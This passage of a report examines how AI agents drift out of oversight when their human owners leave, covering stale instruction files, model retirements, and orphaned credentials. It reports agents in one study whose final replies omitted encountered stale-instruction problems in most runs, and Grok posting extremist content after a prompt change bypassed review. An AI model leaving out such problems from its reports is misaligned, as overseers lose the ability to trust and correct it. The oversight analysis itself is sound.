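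The results fit this explanation but don't isolate it, because Xu and Wu added a sentence without varying the channel. They could, for example, have delivered the same stale text as tool output to see whether agents then ignored it. A simpler explanation is that a written rule usually does represent what the team wants, and the agents had little reason to think otherwise. Each conflict would have looked much the same if the team had been halfway through a move from logging to print. The 90.1% therefore measures how far agents defer to instruction files more than whether they can recognise an old one.

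### When the extra sentence does harm

In the project that is removing MUI, an agent with the extra sentence would have found 132 places in the code that used the library, and might well have added another. Going by Ghimire and Damian's counts, following the sentence would be wrong in most conflicts over dependency rules. It could do more harm in conflicts over security. If old code logs customers' card numbers, and somebody adds an instruction after an audit never to do so, an agent that gives priority to existing code could keep logging them.

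Xu and Wu tested only cases in which the file was out of date. They suggest that model makers train models to distinguish rules, such as running the tests before a commit, from descriptions of the code, which a model can check. But developers often phrase descriptions as commands, and the ban on MUI would fail any check against the current code. Ghimire and Damian rely more on the person who writes the rule, who they suggest should state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change, which is a short form of rationale.

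Asking an agent to report every disagreement is less risky than asking it to follow the code, because a report is useful whichever side is wrong. Xu and Wu tested the two requests only together, so their results don't show how well the request to report would work alone.

Neither half would help much with the refund agent. Its midnight rule is obsolete because the retailer changed its payment provider, but nothing the agent reads while handling a refund contradicts the rule, so the agent would keep delaying payments.

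### Agents work around a stale line and leave it there

A missing folder is easier to notice than an outdated convention because it produces an error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when instructions are out of date, using three real stale lines from instruction files in active open-source projects. One was a command for running tests in a folder that developers had since moved, another named the file that held a piece of code, and the third was part of a list of steps for adding a component. Maintainers had edited the files 2, 13 and 4 times, respectively, after the lines became wrong, but left the lines in place each time.

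The researchers prepared 22 bug-fixing tasks in these projects and tested each with the stale line, with a corrected line, and with the line deleted. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted every task five to seven times under each condition, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how often an agent ran, read or wrote something at the old location.

| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Deleted |
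|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and the success rate hardly differed between the versions. Anyone judging by results alone would have concluded that the stale lines did no harm.

The test command did the most damage. Because the folder no longer existed, the testing program ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had chained the command to another that shortens long output, and the computer reported only whether the second command had worked, so a failed check looked like a success. This happened at least once in 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, it happened on the first check after the model fixed the bug.

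The agents usually recovered. The output often still included a message that no tests had run, and in 76 of the 78 runs that used the old location, the agent went on to run real tests. Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run (7.8 instead of 5.8), and the researchers could not detect a difference in the other cases. The extra calls are few, but they recur in every session that reaches the outdated line.

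The agents' omissions matter more for oversight. Agents used an old location in 133 runs, and the final reply mentioned the problem in only 21 of them. No reply suggested correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. In 22 runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file in its reply, often explaining that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. Leaving the file unedited seems reasonable, since the researchers had asked only for a bug fix and many teams would object if an agent rewrote its own instructions unasked. But a maintainer who reads only the final reply usually won't learn that the file needs attention. These runs didn't test whether agents can repair such records on request.

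The damage could be greater in other work. The researchers had planted most of the bugs, which were small, and each project had good tests for an agent to find once the first attempt failed. An agent whose project has no other tests might stop at a check that tested nothing. Three lines and two models from one vendor are also too few to estimate how often stale instructions cause trouble in general.

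Deleting an outdated instruction helped less than correcting it. When the steps for adding a component were deleted, agents still guessed the old folder in a quarter of the runs, apparently from the structure of the code. When the wrong test command was deleted, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as before, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

Evidence on how agents perform without instructions is mixed. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents with no written standard made the better coding choice in 33% of decisions, while agents given a standard that prescribed a worse practice never did. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that after public projects began using agents, code complexity rose by 27% in projects with AI configuration files and by 53% in those without. The projects with these files were far more popular on average,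 and their developers may simply have been more careful.

### When the vendor retires the model

A team can use the same prompt for years, but it usually has to switch models in that time because providers retire old ones. The table gives some recent examples from OpenAI's public schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Date in the model's name | Notice of retirement | End of service |
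|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

These models last 12 to 21 months. The refund agent's configuration includes the line "Stay on the 2028 model. Do not upgrade." If vendors still retire models this quickly in 2030, Ruth will not be able to follow that instruction unless the retailer pays for dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases, or runs a model on its own computers. Otherwise, she will have to replace the model without knowing why Ines or Tomasz wanted to keep it.

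Notice periods are short and can change. Anthropic now promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, down from at least six months, subject to a footnote, in an earlier version of its *Model Deprecations*. A successor relying on an old handover note could therefore expect three times as much warning as she would get. OpenAI states a minimum of six months for generally available models, although its own list gives GPT-4.1 only three. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Both companies e-mail customers who are using an affected model, but these warnings are missed if nobody still reads the messages.

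Other parts of a configuration can expire too. OpenAI scheduled three services to shut down on 30 November 2026. They were its store of reusable prompts, its Agent Builder tool for assembling agents, and Evals, where teams keep and run test cases and which had already become read-only. A team that relied on all three would have to move its prompts, agents and test cases by then. Anthropic's latest interface rejects any request that sets the model's temperature, a number that controls how much its answers vary, so a successor may inherit a carefully chosen value that she can no longer use.

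Some failures are obvious. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of Make, a service for automating office tasks, that automations using two retired Claude models would fail the next time they ran. An automation that runs once a quarter could fail months after customers had updated the others. When OpenAI withdrew two models from its Codex coding agent, its July 2026 release notes listed where customers should look for the old settings, including workspace defaults, custom agents and scheduled tasks.

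### What an average score hides

A replacement model that works, but differently, is harder to deal with. *RETAIN* (2024), which presents a tool for this problem, defines migration as reworking prompts so that a different model does the same task consistently. Prompts could also lose accuracy without a deliberate migration. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), Ma, Yang and Kästner found that 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model they tested became less accurate after vendor updates. Those were much older models, and customers who used OpenAI's general model name got the updates automatically.

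A more recent study, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), put 900 public test questions to three successive models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model name. Each model answered every question 50 times, to allow for variation between its answers. The study counted performance on a question as clearly better or worse if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points between models and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels as a check, the method found practically no changes.

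| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score | Questions clearly better | Questions clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
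| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made some answers worse, even when the average improved. A team that looks only at the average could approve a new model that reliably fails at something the old one did well.

The size of the drop in following instructions also depends on the scoring rule. The 3.9-point drop came almost entirely from formatting, and it shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used a more tolerant scorer. A person might not notice an extra line at the top of an answer, but it could stop a payment system that expects only a number. The team therefore has to know which people or systems use the agent's output, and this kind of knowledge is lost when the people who have it leave.

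Running each test once before and after an upgrade would have caught fewer than half of the real losses. Xu and Wu simulated this by picking one of the 50 attempts at random. In 202 cases a model had become clearly worse, but the single-run comparison showed a correct answer turning into a wrong one in only 87 of them. It showed the same change in 88 other cases, most of which were inconclusive or had no meaningful difference.

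Xu and Wu used single questions rather than agents at work, and they chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, so the percentages won't apply directly to a refund desk. But they mention an evaluation of 711 business workflows by the company Toloka, which also found tasks on which GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5.

### Why an old evaluation set can miss new failures

Teams often build an evaluation set from an agent's mistakes. When the agent does something wrong, they change the prompt and add the case as a test so that the mistake doesn't return. After a few years, the set is a good record of the old model's mistakes.

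Suppose the old model mishandled 10 of 1,000 kinds of request, and the team wrote a test for each of those 10. The new model handles all 10 but fails on 8 others. It passes every test because nobody wrote tests for requests the old model had always handled well, yet the number of failures has barely changed. These numbers are invented, but Xu and Wu's results suggest the situation is common, since every comparison they made showed both gains and losses.

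Tests can also become too easy. When Xu and Wu were choosing their questions, they tried 30 from each of several well-known public sets. In MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge, only 2 of the 30 gave varied results, meaning that at least one of the three models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. Questions that every model always answers correctly can't reveal any difference between them. A company's own tests can also become this easy, and a perfect score may then reassure its staff without giving them useful information.

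A test's expected answers may also be out of date. If Ines wrote a test to confirm that the refund agent queues payments around midnight, that test will fail when Ruth removes the obsolete rule. Ruth might reasonably take the failure as evidence that the retailer still needs the rule. No study has measured how often this happens with agents.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. This comparison covers ordinary work that an evaluation set built from old failures leaves out, but a team can run it only while the old model is still available. With 60 days' notice, a team that has to spend the first month finding out what its agent is for may run out of time.

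Replacing the model can also change the effect of a stale instruction. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that when a bug report named the faulty function, Haiku looked in the obsolete folder from the instruction file in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet did so in 12 of 20. An outdated line that did little harm for years could therefore start to matter after a model upgrade.

### Grok's two prompt failures

Two failures of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are easy to confuse. Both involved the account Grok uses to answer people on the social network X. Grok was acting there as a chatbot rather than a full agent, but it posted publicly without anyone approving each reply.

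In May 2025 Grok's account began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said on 15 May that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt the day before, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. According to xAI's explanation, the problem arose because one person could put new text into service without a second person's approval, not because of outdated instructions or lost knowledge.

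On 8 July 2025, xAI's Grok account on X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said on 12 July that an update to software upstream of the bot had unintentionally added instructions the company no longer used, and had been active for 16 hours. As with the Power Peg code at Knight Capital, the old instructions had stayed in the system until a later change brought them back into use.

To find the cause, xAI tested Grok with different parts of the text removed and identified three lines as mainly responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together, they led the bot to echo extremist posts.

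Both explanations come from xAI itself. If they are right, the measures it announced in May targeted a different problem from the one that arose in July. Requiring review of every prompt change can stop an employee from adding a line on their own, but reviewers also have to know which old instructions remain elsewhere in the software and what could reactivate them.

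## How agents end up without an owner

A retirement notice from a vendor or a failed test helps only if somebody is responsible for acting on it. An agent can lose that person without anybody deciding that it should, because a company's process for departing employees deals with their accounts, and the agent may not depend on any of those accounts. The evidence on accounts and credentials comes mostly from product documentation. The surveys and counts cover current agents, but nobody seems to have tracked a group of agents as their owners left, so we don't know how often a departure leaves an agent without an owner.

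### When the account closes

An employee who builds an agent has to give it a way to sign in to the systems it uses. Her own login, or an account her team already shares, works immediately, but setting up a separate account takes time. In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 27% said that handling sign-in and credentials for a typical agent took at least four days of engineering time.

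When she leaves, the company closes her account. Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* lists steps that a company can automate, such as disabling the account, removing the user from groups and revoking her refresh tokens. Those tokens let software keep acting for her without a new sign-in. These steps all apply to the person, so their effect on the agent depends on whose credentials it uses. The table's last column shows how many of Baron's respondents said their agents typically work that way (they could give several answers). The middle column is based on how such accounts work, not on the survey.

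| The agent signs in as | When the company closes the employee's account | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The employee herself | The agent stops once its current session runs out | 31% |
| A shared account | The agent keeps running unless somebody changes the password | 43% |
| An application or workload (an account for software) | The agent keeps running | 52% |
| Itself, with its own dedicated identity | The agent keeps running | 36% |

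People at least notice when an agent stops. If Tomasz had connected the refund agent to the payment system with his own login, refunds would have stopped soon after his last day and customers would have complained. Staff might still have spent days looking for a fault in the agent, when nobody had changed its instructions. An agent with several connections can also fail partially. For example, it might still read orders through a shared account while every payment fails.

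An agent that keeps running gives no sign that it has lost its owner. Simform, a software consultancy, gives the example of a finance manager who builds an agent to reconcile accounts in March and resigns in September. HR disables her account, but the agent keeps running under her name. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an analysis by the security company Arrakis, in which 19% of agents had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired.

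### Owners who change jobs

Ownership can also lapse when nobody resigns. Suppose Tomasz had moved to the marketing department instead of leaving. His login and the agent would both still work, but he would no longer hear about changes at the payment provider, and his new manager would have no reason to give him time for refunds. The company would also have no reason to close his account, which could have stopped the agent by accident.

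The agent's permissions may also change with the move. In Baron's survey, 23% of respondents said an agent's access typically follows the permissions of the person who requests the action. If Tomasz's new job gave him access to customers' marketing profiles, an agent that acted with his permissions could read them too, even though nobody had edited the agent.

An agent can also lose its owner when a project ends. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) describes a team that creates an agent for one project, then moves on to the next and leaves the agent behind with its credentials. Microsoft has separate workflow templates for when an agent's sponsor leaves and when the sponsor changes roles. The second kind usually needs a change in a staff record to trigger it. If a reorganisation gives the refund desk to another department but leaves everybody's job title and manager the same, the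 record doesn't change and the workflow may not start.

### What the 2026 surveys counted

Figures on ownership come mainly from the Arrakis analysis and three Cloud Security Alliance surveys: *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) and Baron's report. A company that sells security products for agents commissioned each survey, and Arrakis studied its own customers. The sample size and dates for the Zenity survey come from Claw Times, a news aggregator.

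| Sponsor | Coverage | Result closest to ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 9% said no team clearly owned decisions about how agents sign in and what they can access |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 21% had a formal process for retiring agents |
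| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had defined ownership. The most common answer was 26–50% of agents |
| Arrakis | Thousands of agents at its customers, over 12 weeks | 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days |

In the Aembit survey, an "owner" is a department, most commonly security (28%), followed by development or engineering (21%) and IT (19%). A company where the security department makes these decisions may still be unable to name anybody who is answerable for a particular agent, so the 9% is poor evidence about orphaned agents. One headline result, that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's, is also weaker than it sounds, because it includes everybody who didn't claim to distinguish them *very* clearly. In the same survey, 69% agreed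 that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever initiated them.

In the Token Security survey, respondents reported discoveries, which by Simko's account meant an "AI agent or autonomous workflow" created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams. This could include an ordinary scheduled script. Discovered agents are no longer unknown, and the survey couldn't count those still hidden. The result therefore doesn't show that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, as the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) claimed in its headline. An agent unknown to the security team may also have an owner, such as the developer who built it last month and uses it every day.

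In the same survey, 65% of respondents said their organisation had experienced an incident involving an agent in the previous year. Of these, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses. The published results do not connect these incidents to missing owners. The respondents may also have been unusually interested in the subject. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be the invitation to this survey, describes participation as voluntary and offers prizes.

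Zenity came closest to measuring how many agents lack an owner, by asking what share of an organisation's agents had defined ownership. But respondents need a complete list of agents to answer accurately, and organisations with the most orphaned agents are probably the least likely to have one. All three surveys report what people believe about their companies, not counts of agents.

Arrakis examined agents, but it measured when they last ran, not whether anybody owned them. Some of the agents ran weekly, monthly or quarterly, and under a 60-day rule a quarterly agent with an attentive owner would count as dormant about a third of the time. Such schedules can't explain the 44% that had not run for 180 days, although a yearly task could explain a few of those. Arrakis's chief executive says the agents are dormant because "in most companies nobody owns it", which is plausible, but he is selling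 a remedy.

Dormant agents can still do harm. About a quarter of those in the Arrakis analysis would start on receiving an unsigned webhook, a message from outside the organisation whose sender the agent cannot verify. In some cases, anyone who knew the web address could start the agent with all its old access. But a search for inactive agents would miss the refund agent, which runs every day even though it has lost both its authors.

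### Putting a name on every agent

The technical remedies are an inventory, a named owner with a deputy, separate credentials, expiry dates, automatic reassignment and a retirement process that removes access. Entra Agent ID, part of the Microsoft directory that companies use to manage sign-ins, includes a version of each.

An inventory works best if nobody has to remember to add to it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, creates a directory identity as soon as somebody starts an agent. Simform reports that this has been compulsory for new agents since July 2026. Staff can then look up an agent's status, permissions and recent sign-ins. But an agent that works through a shared account or an employee's login may appear in the directory only as that account. Finding such an agent requires searching logs, keys and scheduled jobs.

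In Microsoft's terms, an agent's "owner" is a technical administrator who manages its settings and credentials, and an agent doesn't have to have one. The "sponsor" is the person who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Every agent identity must have a sponsor at creation. If nobody chooses one, the job usually falls to the creator, who knows the agent best but whose departure would do the most damage.

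Having a deputy reduces this risk. In *The Risks When An AI Leader Leaves a Company*, Mousicos (2026) advises businesses to have one or two backup experts, since colleagues may not understand the workflows that one enthusiast built. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for each agent, and some kinds of group can be sponsors. A group helps because new team members become sponsors when they join it, but each member may assume that someone else is watching the agent.

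Giving the agent its own credentials keeps it from stopping suddenly when the company closes an employee's account, and makes it easier to see who did what. But it also removes a crude safeguard, because the agent no longer stops when its creator leaves and can outlast any number of owners. The company therefore needs another way to make sure that an unwanted agent eventually stops.

A company can set an agent's access to expire on a certain date unless its sponsor asks for more time. Microsoft is also previewing a policy for inactive agents, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to the company's documentation. Administrators who turn the policy on can have the directory notify an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disable the agent after 90 and delete it after 455.

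Those intervals are too short for some agents. A quarter lasts 90 to 92 days, so the policy could disable an agent that runs on the first day of each quarter just before its next job. It would disable an agent that prepares the annual accounts nine months before anybody needed it. Administrators can limit which agents the policy covers, but they must know which ones go a long time between runs. The policy also would not disable a busy orphan like the refund agent. To deal with such agents, a company needs regular reviews in which a sponsor confirms that the agent is still necessary. In May, Microsoft (2026) staff told customers that such reviews were still manual. The company has since documented preview policies that can require periodic confirmation and a minimum number of sponsors.

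Retiring an agent requires shutting off every way it can access systems. An agent in Microsoft's directory can have a user account, with a mailbox and a presence in chat, as well as the identity it uses to reach other systems. Rencore's governance software checks for agents whose user account is disabled but whose identity is still active. Colleagues would think such an agent was gone, but it could still act. Disabling the identity also doesn't cancel a key that an outside company issued, so somebody must ask the payment provider to revoke the refund agent's key.

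Before any of this, a team should find out who depends on the agent. A consultant in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days of activity, including its interactions with other agents, and mapping the business process around it. This would probably show that the warehouse reads the refund agent's notes every week, but it could miss an accountant who uses them once a quarter.

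### What happens when a sponsor leaves

When an agent's sponsor leaves, the directory automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* adds that nobody receives an alert unless an administrator has set up a workflow to send one. The agent keeps its permissions, and without that alert the manager doesn't know that she is now responsible for it.

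The more technical documentation suggests that even the transfer of sponsorship may depend on a workflow. *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes a task that finds every agent a departing user sponsors and replaces the user with their manager as sponsor. Two other tasks e-mail the manager and any co-sponsors. An administrator has to select the tasks for a workflow. Simform concludes that without this workflow no transfer takes place and the agent keeps a former employee as its sponsor. A company can check whether the transfer happens without the workflow by removing a test user who sponsors a test agent.

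The transfer task also needs the departing user's record to name a manager. Simform points out that this field may be empty, for instance because the manager left first, and that Microsoft documents no fallback. *Manager is getting blank when user is getting terminated from Workday*, a forum thread about a different identity product, describes the manager's name disappearing when the HR system records a departure. If this happened before Microsoft's task ran, the task would have nobody to transfer the agents to. The thread is only one anecdote, but the fault is easy to check for.

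If everything works, the manager gets the e-mail. Microsoft's sample text says that a colleague has moved and "you have taken over their agent ID sponsorships", but it doesn't list the agents or explain what they do. EmpowerID, another identity product, documents a process that requires approval before each transfer of responsibility to a manager. Approval shows that somebody saw the request, but a busy manager can approve a dozen requests without opening any of them.

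Managers can also collect agents faster than they can learn about them. If a manager has eight staff who each sponsor five agents, and two staff resign every year, she will have inherited 20 agents after two years. When she leaves, they all pass to her manager, who is further from the work. Throughout, the company's inventory would show a current employee's name beside every agent.

A complete list of names is still useful. Staff can see whom to call, the vendor knows where to send warnings, and the list helps where a law requires an organisation to assign human overseers. But it doesn't give a new owner any understanding of the agent, which takes a proper handover. Microsoft expects sponsors to judge, during a security incident, whether an agent's behaviour is normal and whether to suspend it. If the refund agent passed from Tomasz to the head of payments with only a change of name on the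 list, she would have the authority to make that decision but would not know why the agent holds back refunds around midnight.

She might suspend the refund agent to be safe and then be unable to turn it back on. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records a September correction clarifying that a sponsor can disable an agent but needs a technical owner or an administrator to restore it. Technical owners are optional, so the only person able to help might be an administrator who had never heard of the agent.

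## How lost knowledge weakens monitoring, judgement and intervention

The head of payments, newly listed as the refund agent's sponsor, could suspend it on her first day, but she might not notice a reason to, or might not trust her own judgement if she did. Nobody seems to have measured how well people oversee the same agent before and after the overseer changes. The closest evidence concerns auditors and legislators, who check on organisations they don't run and are regularly replaced by newcomers.

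### What each task loses

Monitoring depends on a baseline. Suppose the refund agent began refunding delivery fees by mistake in the weeks between Tomasz's departure and Ruth's arrival. Tomasz would have seen the daily total jump. Ruth's four months of figures are flat because the fault was already there on her first day, and the longer she watches, the more normal the total looks. Older data would show the jump, but she would need a reason to look that far back.

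Ruth needs a standard for judging the agent. The returns policy covers the simple cases, but Ines decided case by case how generous the agent should be when a parcel arrived two days late, and she never wrote it down. Ruth will probably use last month's decisions as the standard for this month's. She would notice a sudden change that way, but not a mistake the agent has always made.

Correcting the agent safely requires the reasons for its instructions, and Ruth knows very few of them.

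Stopping an agent takes confidence, because it has a definite cost and the harm it would prevent may never happen. Suppose a day of handling refunds by hand costs the retailer €4,000 and a repeat of the double payments would cost €40,000. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a repeat is above 10%. Two customers report being refunded twice. Ines, who remembers the night when this happened to hundreds of customers, might put the chance of a repeat at 50%. Ruth can't tell whether it is 1% or 50%. She also doesn't know what stopping would cost, because she has never found out who else relies on the agent. She can reasonably ask around first, but the agent will keep issuing refunds in the meantime.

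### Auditors who change

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Someone who has audited the same client for years knows where its errors tend to be, but may also have become too friendly with its managers, or too used to its habits, to question them. American rules therefore require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. When an audit misses a serious error, the company may later have to correct its published accounts. Researchers count these corrections, called restatements, but the count leaves out errors that nobody found.

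The most consistent evidence of harm concerns ordinary staff turnover, which can exceed 20% a year at accounting firms, according to a University at Buffalo news article (Richter, 2025). Ma, Wan and colleagues (*Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality*, 2022) used the résumés of more than 106,000 auditors at the four largest firms. Offices that lost more people had more clients that restated their annual reports, and more often gave a wrong opinion on a client's internal controls. The effect was stronger when the people who left were experienced, and it fell mostly on complex clients. Hu, Liu and colleagues (*Audit Personnel Turnover, Auditor Labor Market, and Audit Quality*, 2025) found a similar pattern in 200,708 LinkedIn profiles. Khavis and Szerwo (*Audit-Employee Turnover, Audit Delivery, and Auditor-Client Realignment*, 2025) link turnover to audits that were later, more expensive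 and less thorough.

These studies probably overlap, since they all draw on career records from large American firms. They also can't easily rule out that overwork causes both staff losses and mistakes. Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality* describes research that found audits were better where more of the same people returned the next year and worse where workloads were heavier.

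The compulsory handover between lead partners seems to do much less harm. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the regulator of American auditors to study 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The five-year rule accounted for 62% of the 3,852 changes of lead partner. By nearly every measure, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had been in charge. It didn't decline towards the end of the five years, and there was little sign that new partners brought a "fresh look". The one exception was that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a handover. Earlier studies of compulsory rotation disagreed on whether quality rose, fell or stayed the same.

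Audit firms work to achieve this result. Lead partners generally put in more hours in their first year with a client, but at large, complex clients the extra hours came in the outgoing partner's last year, which suggests that the successor was already shadowing her. The firm also knows the rotation date years ahead, and the rest of the team can stay. Results are worse when fewer of these conditions hold. When a client moved to a different audit firm, inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's first audit. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of the study, reports more disruption when several members of a team start at once. Ruth's position is much closer to that of a new audit firm than to that of a new partner, because she had no overlap with Tomasz and has no colleague who knew the agent.

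People have long argued about whether companies should also have to change audit firms. Carcello and Nagy compared companies regulators had cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that had no such record. Fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and they found no sign that long relationships made it more likely. The University of Kentucky's *Have You Kept Your Auditor Too Long?* reports that first-year audits more often got a low quality rating and that quality improved significantly afterwards.

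CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reports that Singer and Zhang found misstatements in accounts lasted longer when the auditor had been with the client longer. Misstatements lasted a little under a year on average when the auditor had been with the client for three years or less, and about a year and a half when the auditor had been there for 11 years or more.

These findings can all be true, because a new auditor may be easier to deceive and still be quicker to question an error that everybody else has got used to. But tenure may also have no effect. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* points out that earlier studies tend to compare long relationships with short ones, and that the companies in them differed from the start in ways related to audit quality. An apparent effect of tenure may therefore only reflect which companies keep their auditors. For people who run agents, the finding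 that replacing one well-prepared person differs from replacing everybody is probably more useful, because it doesn't depend on who is right about tenure.

### Legislators who have to leave

Fifteen American states limit how long a person may serve in the state legislature. Legislatures are supposed to check that government agencies carry out the law, so these states show what happens when overseers have to leave while the agencies they oversee remain.

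California's voters passed term limits for state legislators, Proposition 140, in 1990. In a 2004 report for the Public Policy Institute of California, Cain and Kousser counted the requests for information that the legislature sent to agencies with each year's budget. The average fell from 199.2 a year in 1985–1990 to 118.8 in the first six years after the vote. They also measured how much of the governor's proposed spending the legislature changed, using two pairs of budgets from similar political and economic conditions.

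| Share of proposed spending changed | Before limits, under a Democrat (1980–81) | After limits, under a Democrat (2000–01) | Before limits, under a Republican (1987–88) | After limits, under a Republican (1997–98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 31.8% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 3.7% |
| Higher education | 7.7% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Business services | 7.4% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| All three | 19.5% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 6.8% |

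Cain and Kousser conclude that the legislature made roughly half as many changes to the budget after term limits. The totals support this, but the whole decline comes from health care. Legislators changed slightly more of the higher education budget than before, and about twice as much of the business services budget, which is small. If they had simply forgotten how to challenge a budget, changes should have fallen in more than one area.

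The fall in information requests is also hard to attribute to lost memory, because many veterans were still in office during those six years but used their knowledge less. They expected to leave soon, so they had less to gain from a long investigation, and Proposition 140 had also cut their staff. An engineer who reviews an agent on a six-month contract likewise has less reason to start a long investigation.

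The interviews give more support to the idea that knowledge mattered. A former legislative staff member told the researchers that new members "grill the wrong people for the wrong information" at hearings. One senator complained that agencies stall because "they can wait us out". A vendor or another department might try to wait Ruth out in the same way, though a refund agent presumably would not.

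Michigan has had especially short term limits for its legislators. *Limiting More Than Terms?* (Hardwick, 2024) summarises earlier research which found that fewer of them considered oversight of agencies part of their job once the limits applied. The Citizens Research Council's *Strengthening Michigan's Structure for Legislative Oversight* argues that short limits leave members with little sense of what a law was meant to achieve, which makes it harder to ask an agency hard questions. Members who demand a change may also leave office before anyone checks that it happened. The council blames the length of the limits more than the principle, and recommends longer ones in *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018).

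Hardwick surveyed the heads of state agencies in 2016 and found that those in states with term limits dealt with legislators about as often as those elsewhere, but had less contact in which one side sought information from the other. Only 110 of 793 agency heads gave complete answers, so this is suggestive at best.

Legislators may also replace oversight with stricter laws. In *Term-limited legislators use lawmaking to keep a closer hold on policy implementation*, Vakilifathi (2017) collected more than 6,500 sentences from the laws of 42 states on opening and closing charter schools, which are public schools with extra freedom from state rules. After a state adopted term limits, its legislature added 21% more mandatory wording. She argues that legislators who can't stay to watch an agency try to bind it in advance. The study covers only one area of law, but a departing engineer might tighten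 an agent's prompt in her last week for the same reason. Her stricter rules protect the retailer until circumstances change, and then someone who never met her has to work out what they were for.

### Accepted faults and fading lessons

A team can also lose its sense of what is normal without losing any people. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after take-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They investigated, decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and flew again. From then on they compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, and every safe return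 seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules while their idea of an acceptable risk gradually shifted.

Some evidence supports her critics. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned of a catastrophe in a memo six months before the launch, and he and his colleagues argued against launching the night before. Managers overruled them. That looks at least partly like a failure of authority, since some people could see the danger. The case is also famous because it ended in disaster, and people rarely write about the many accepted faults that never hurt anyone.

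An agent's monitoring thresholds could drift in the same way. After a busy week in which nothing goes wrong, somebody raises the refund alert from 40 an hour to 60, and a year later somebody else raises it to 80. Each increase is small relative to the previous threshold. A newcomer might ask why the figure is so high, but she might equally assume that 80 was the original design, because the settings show only the current number.

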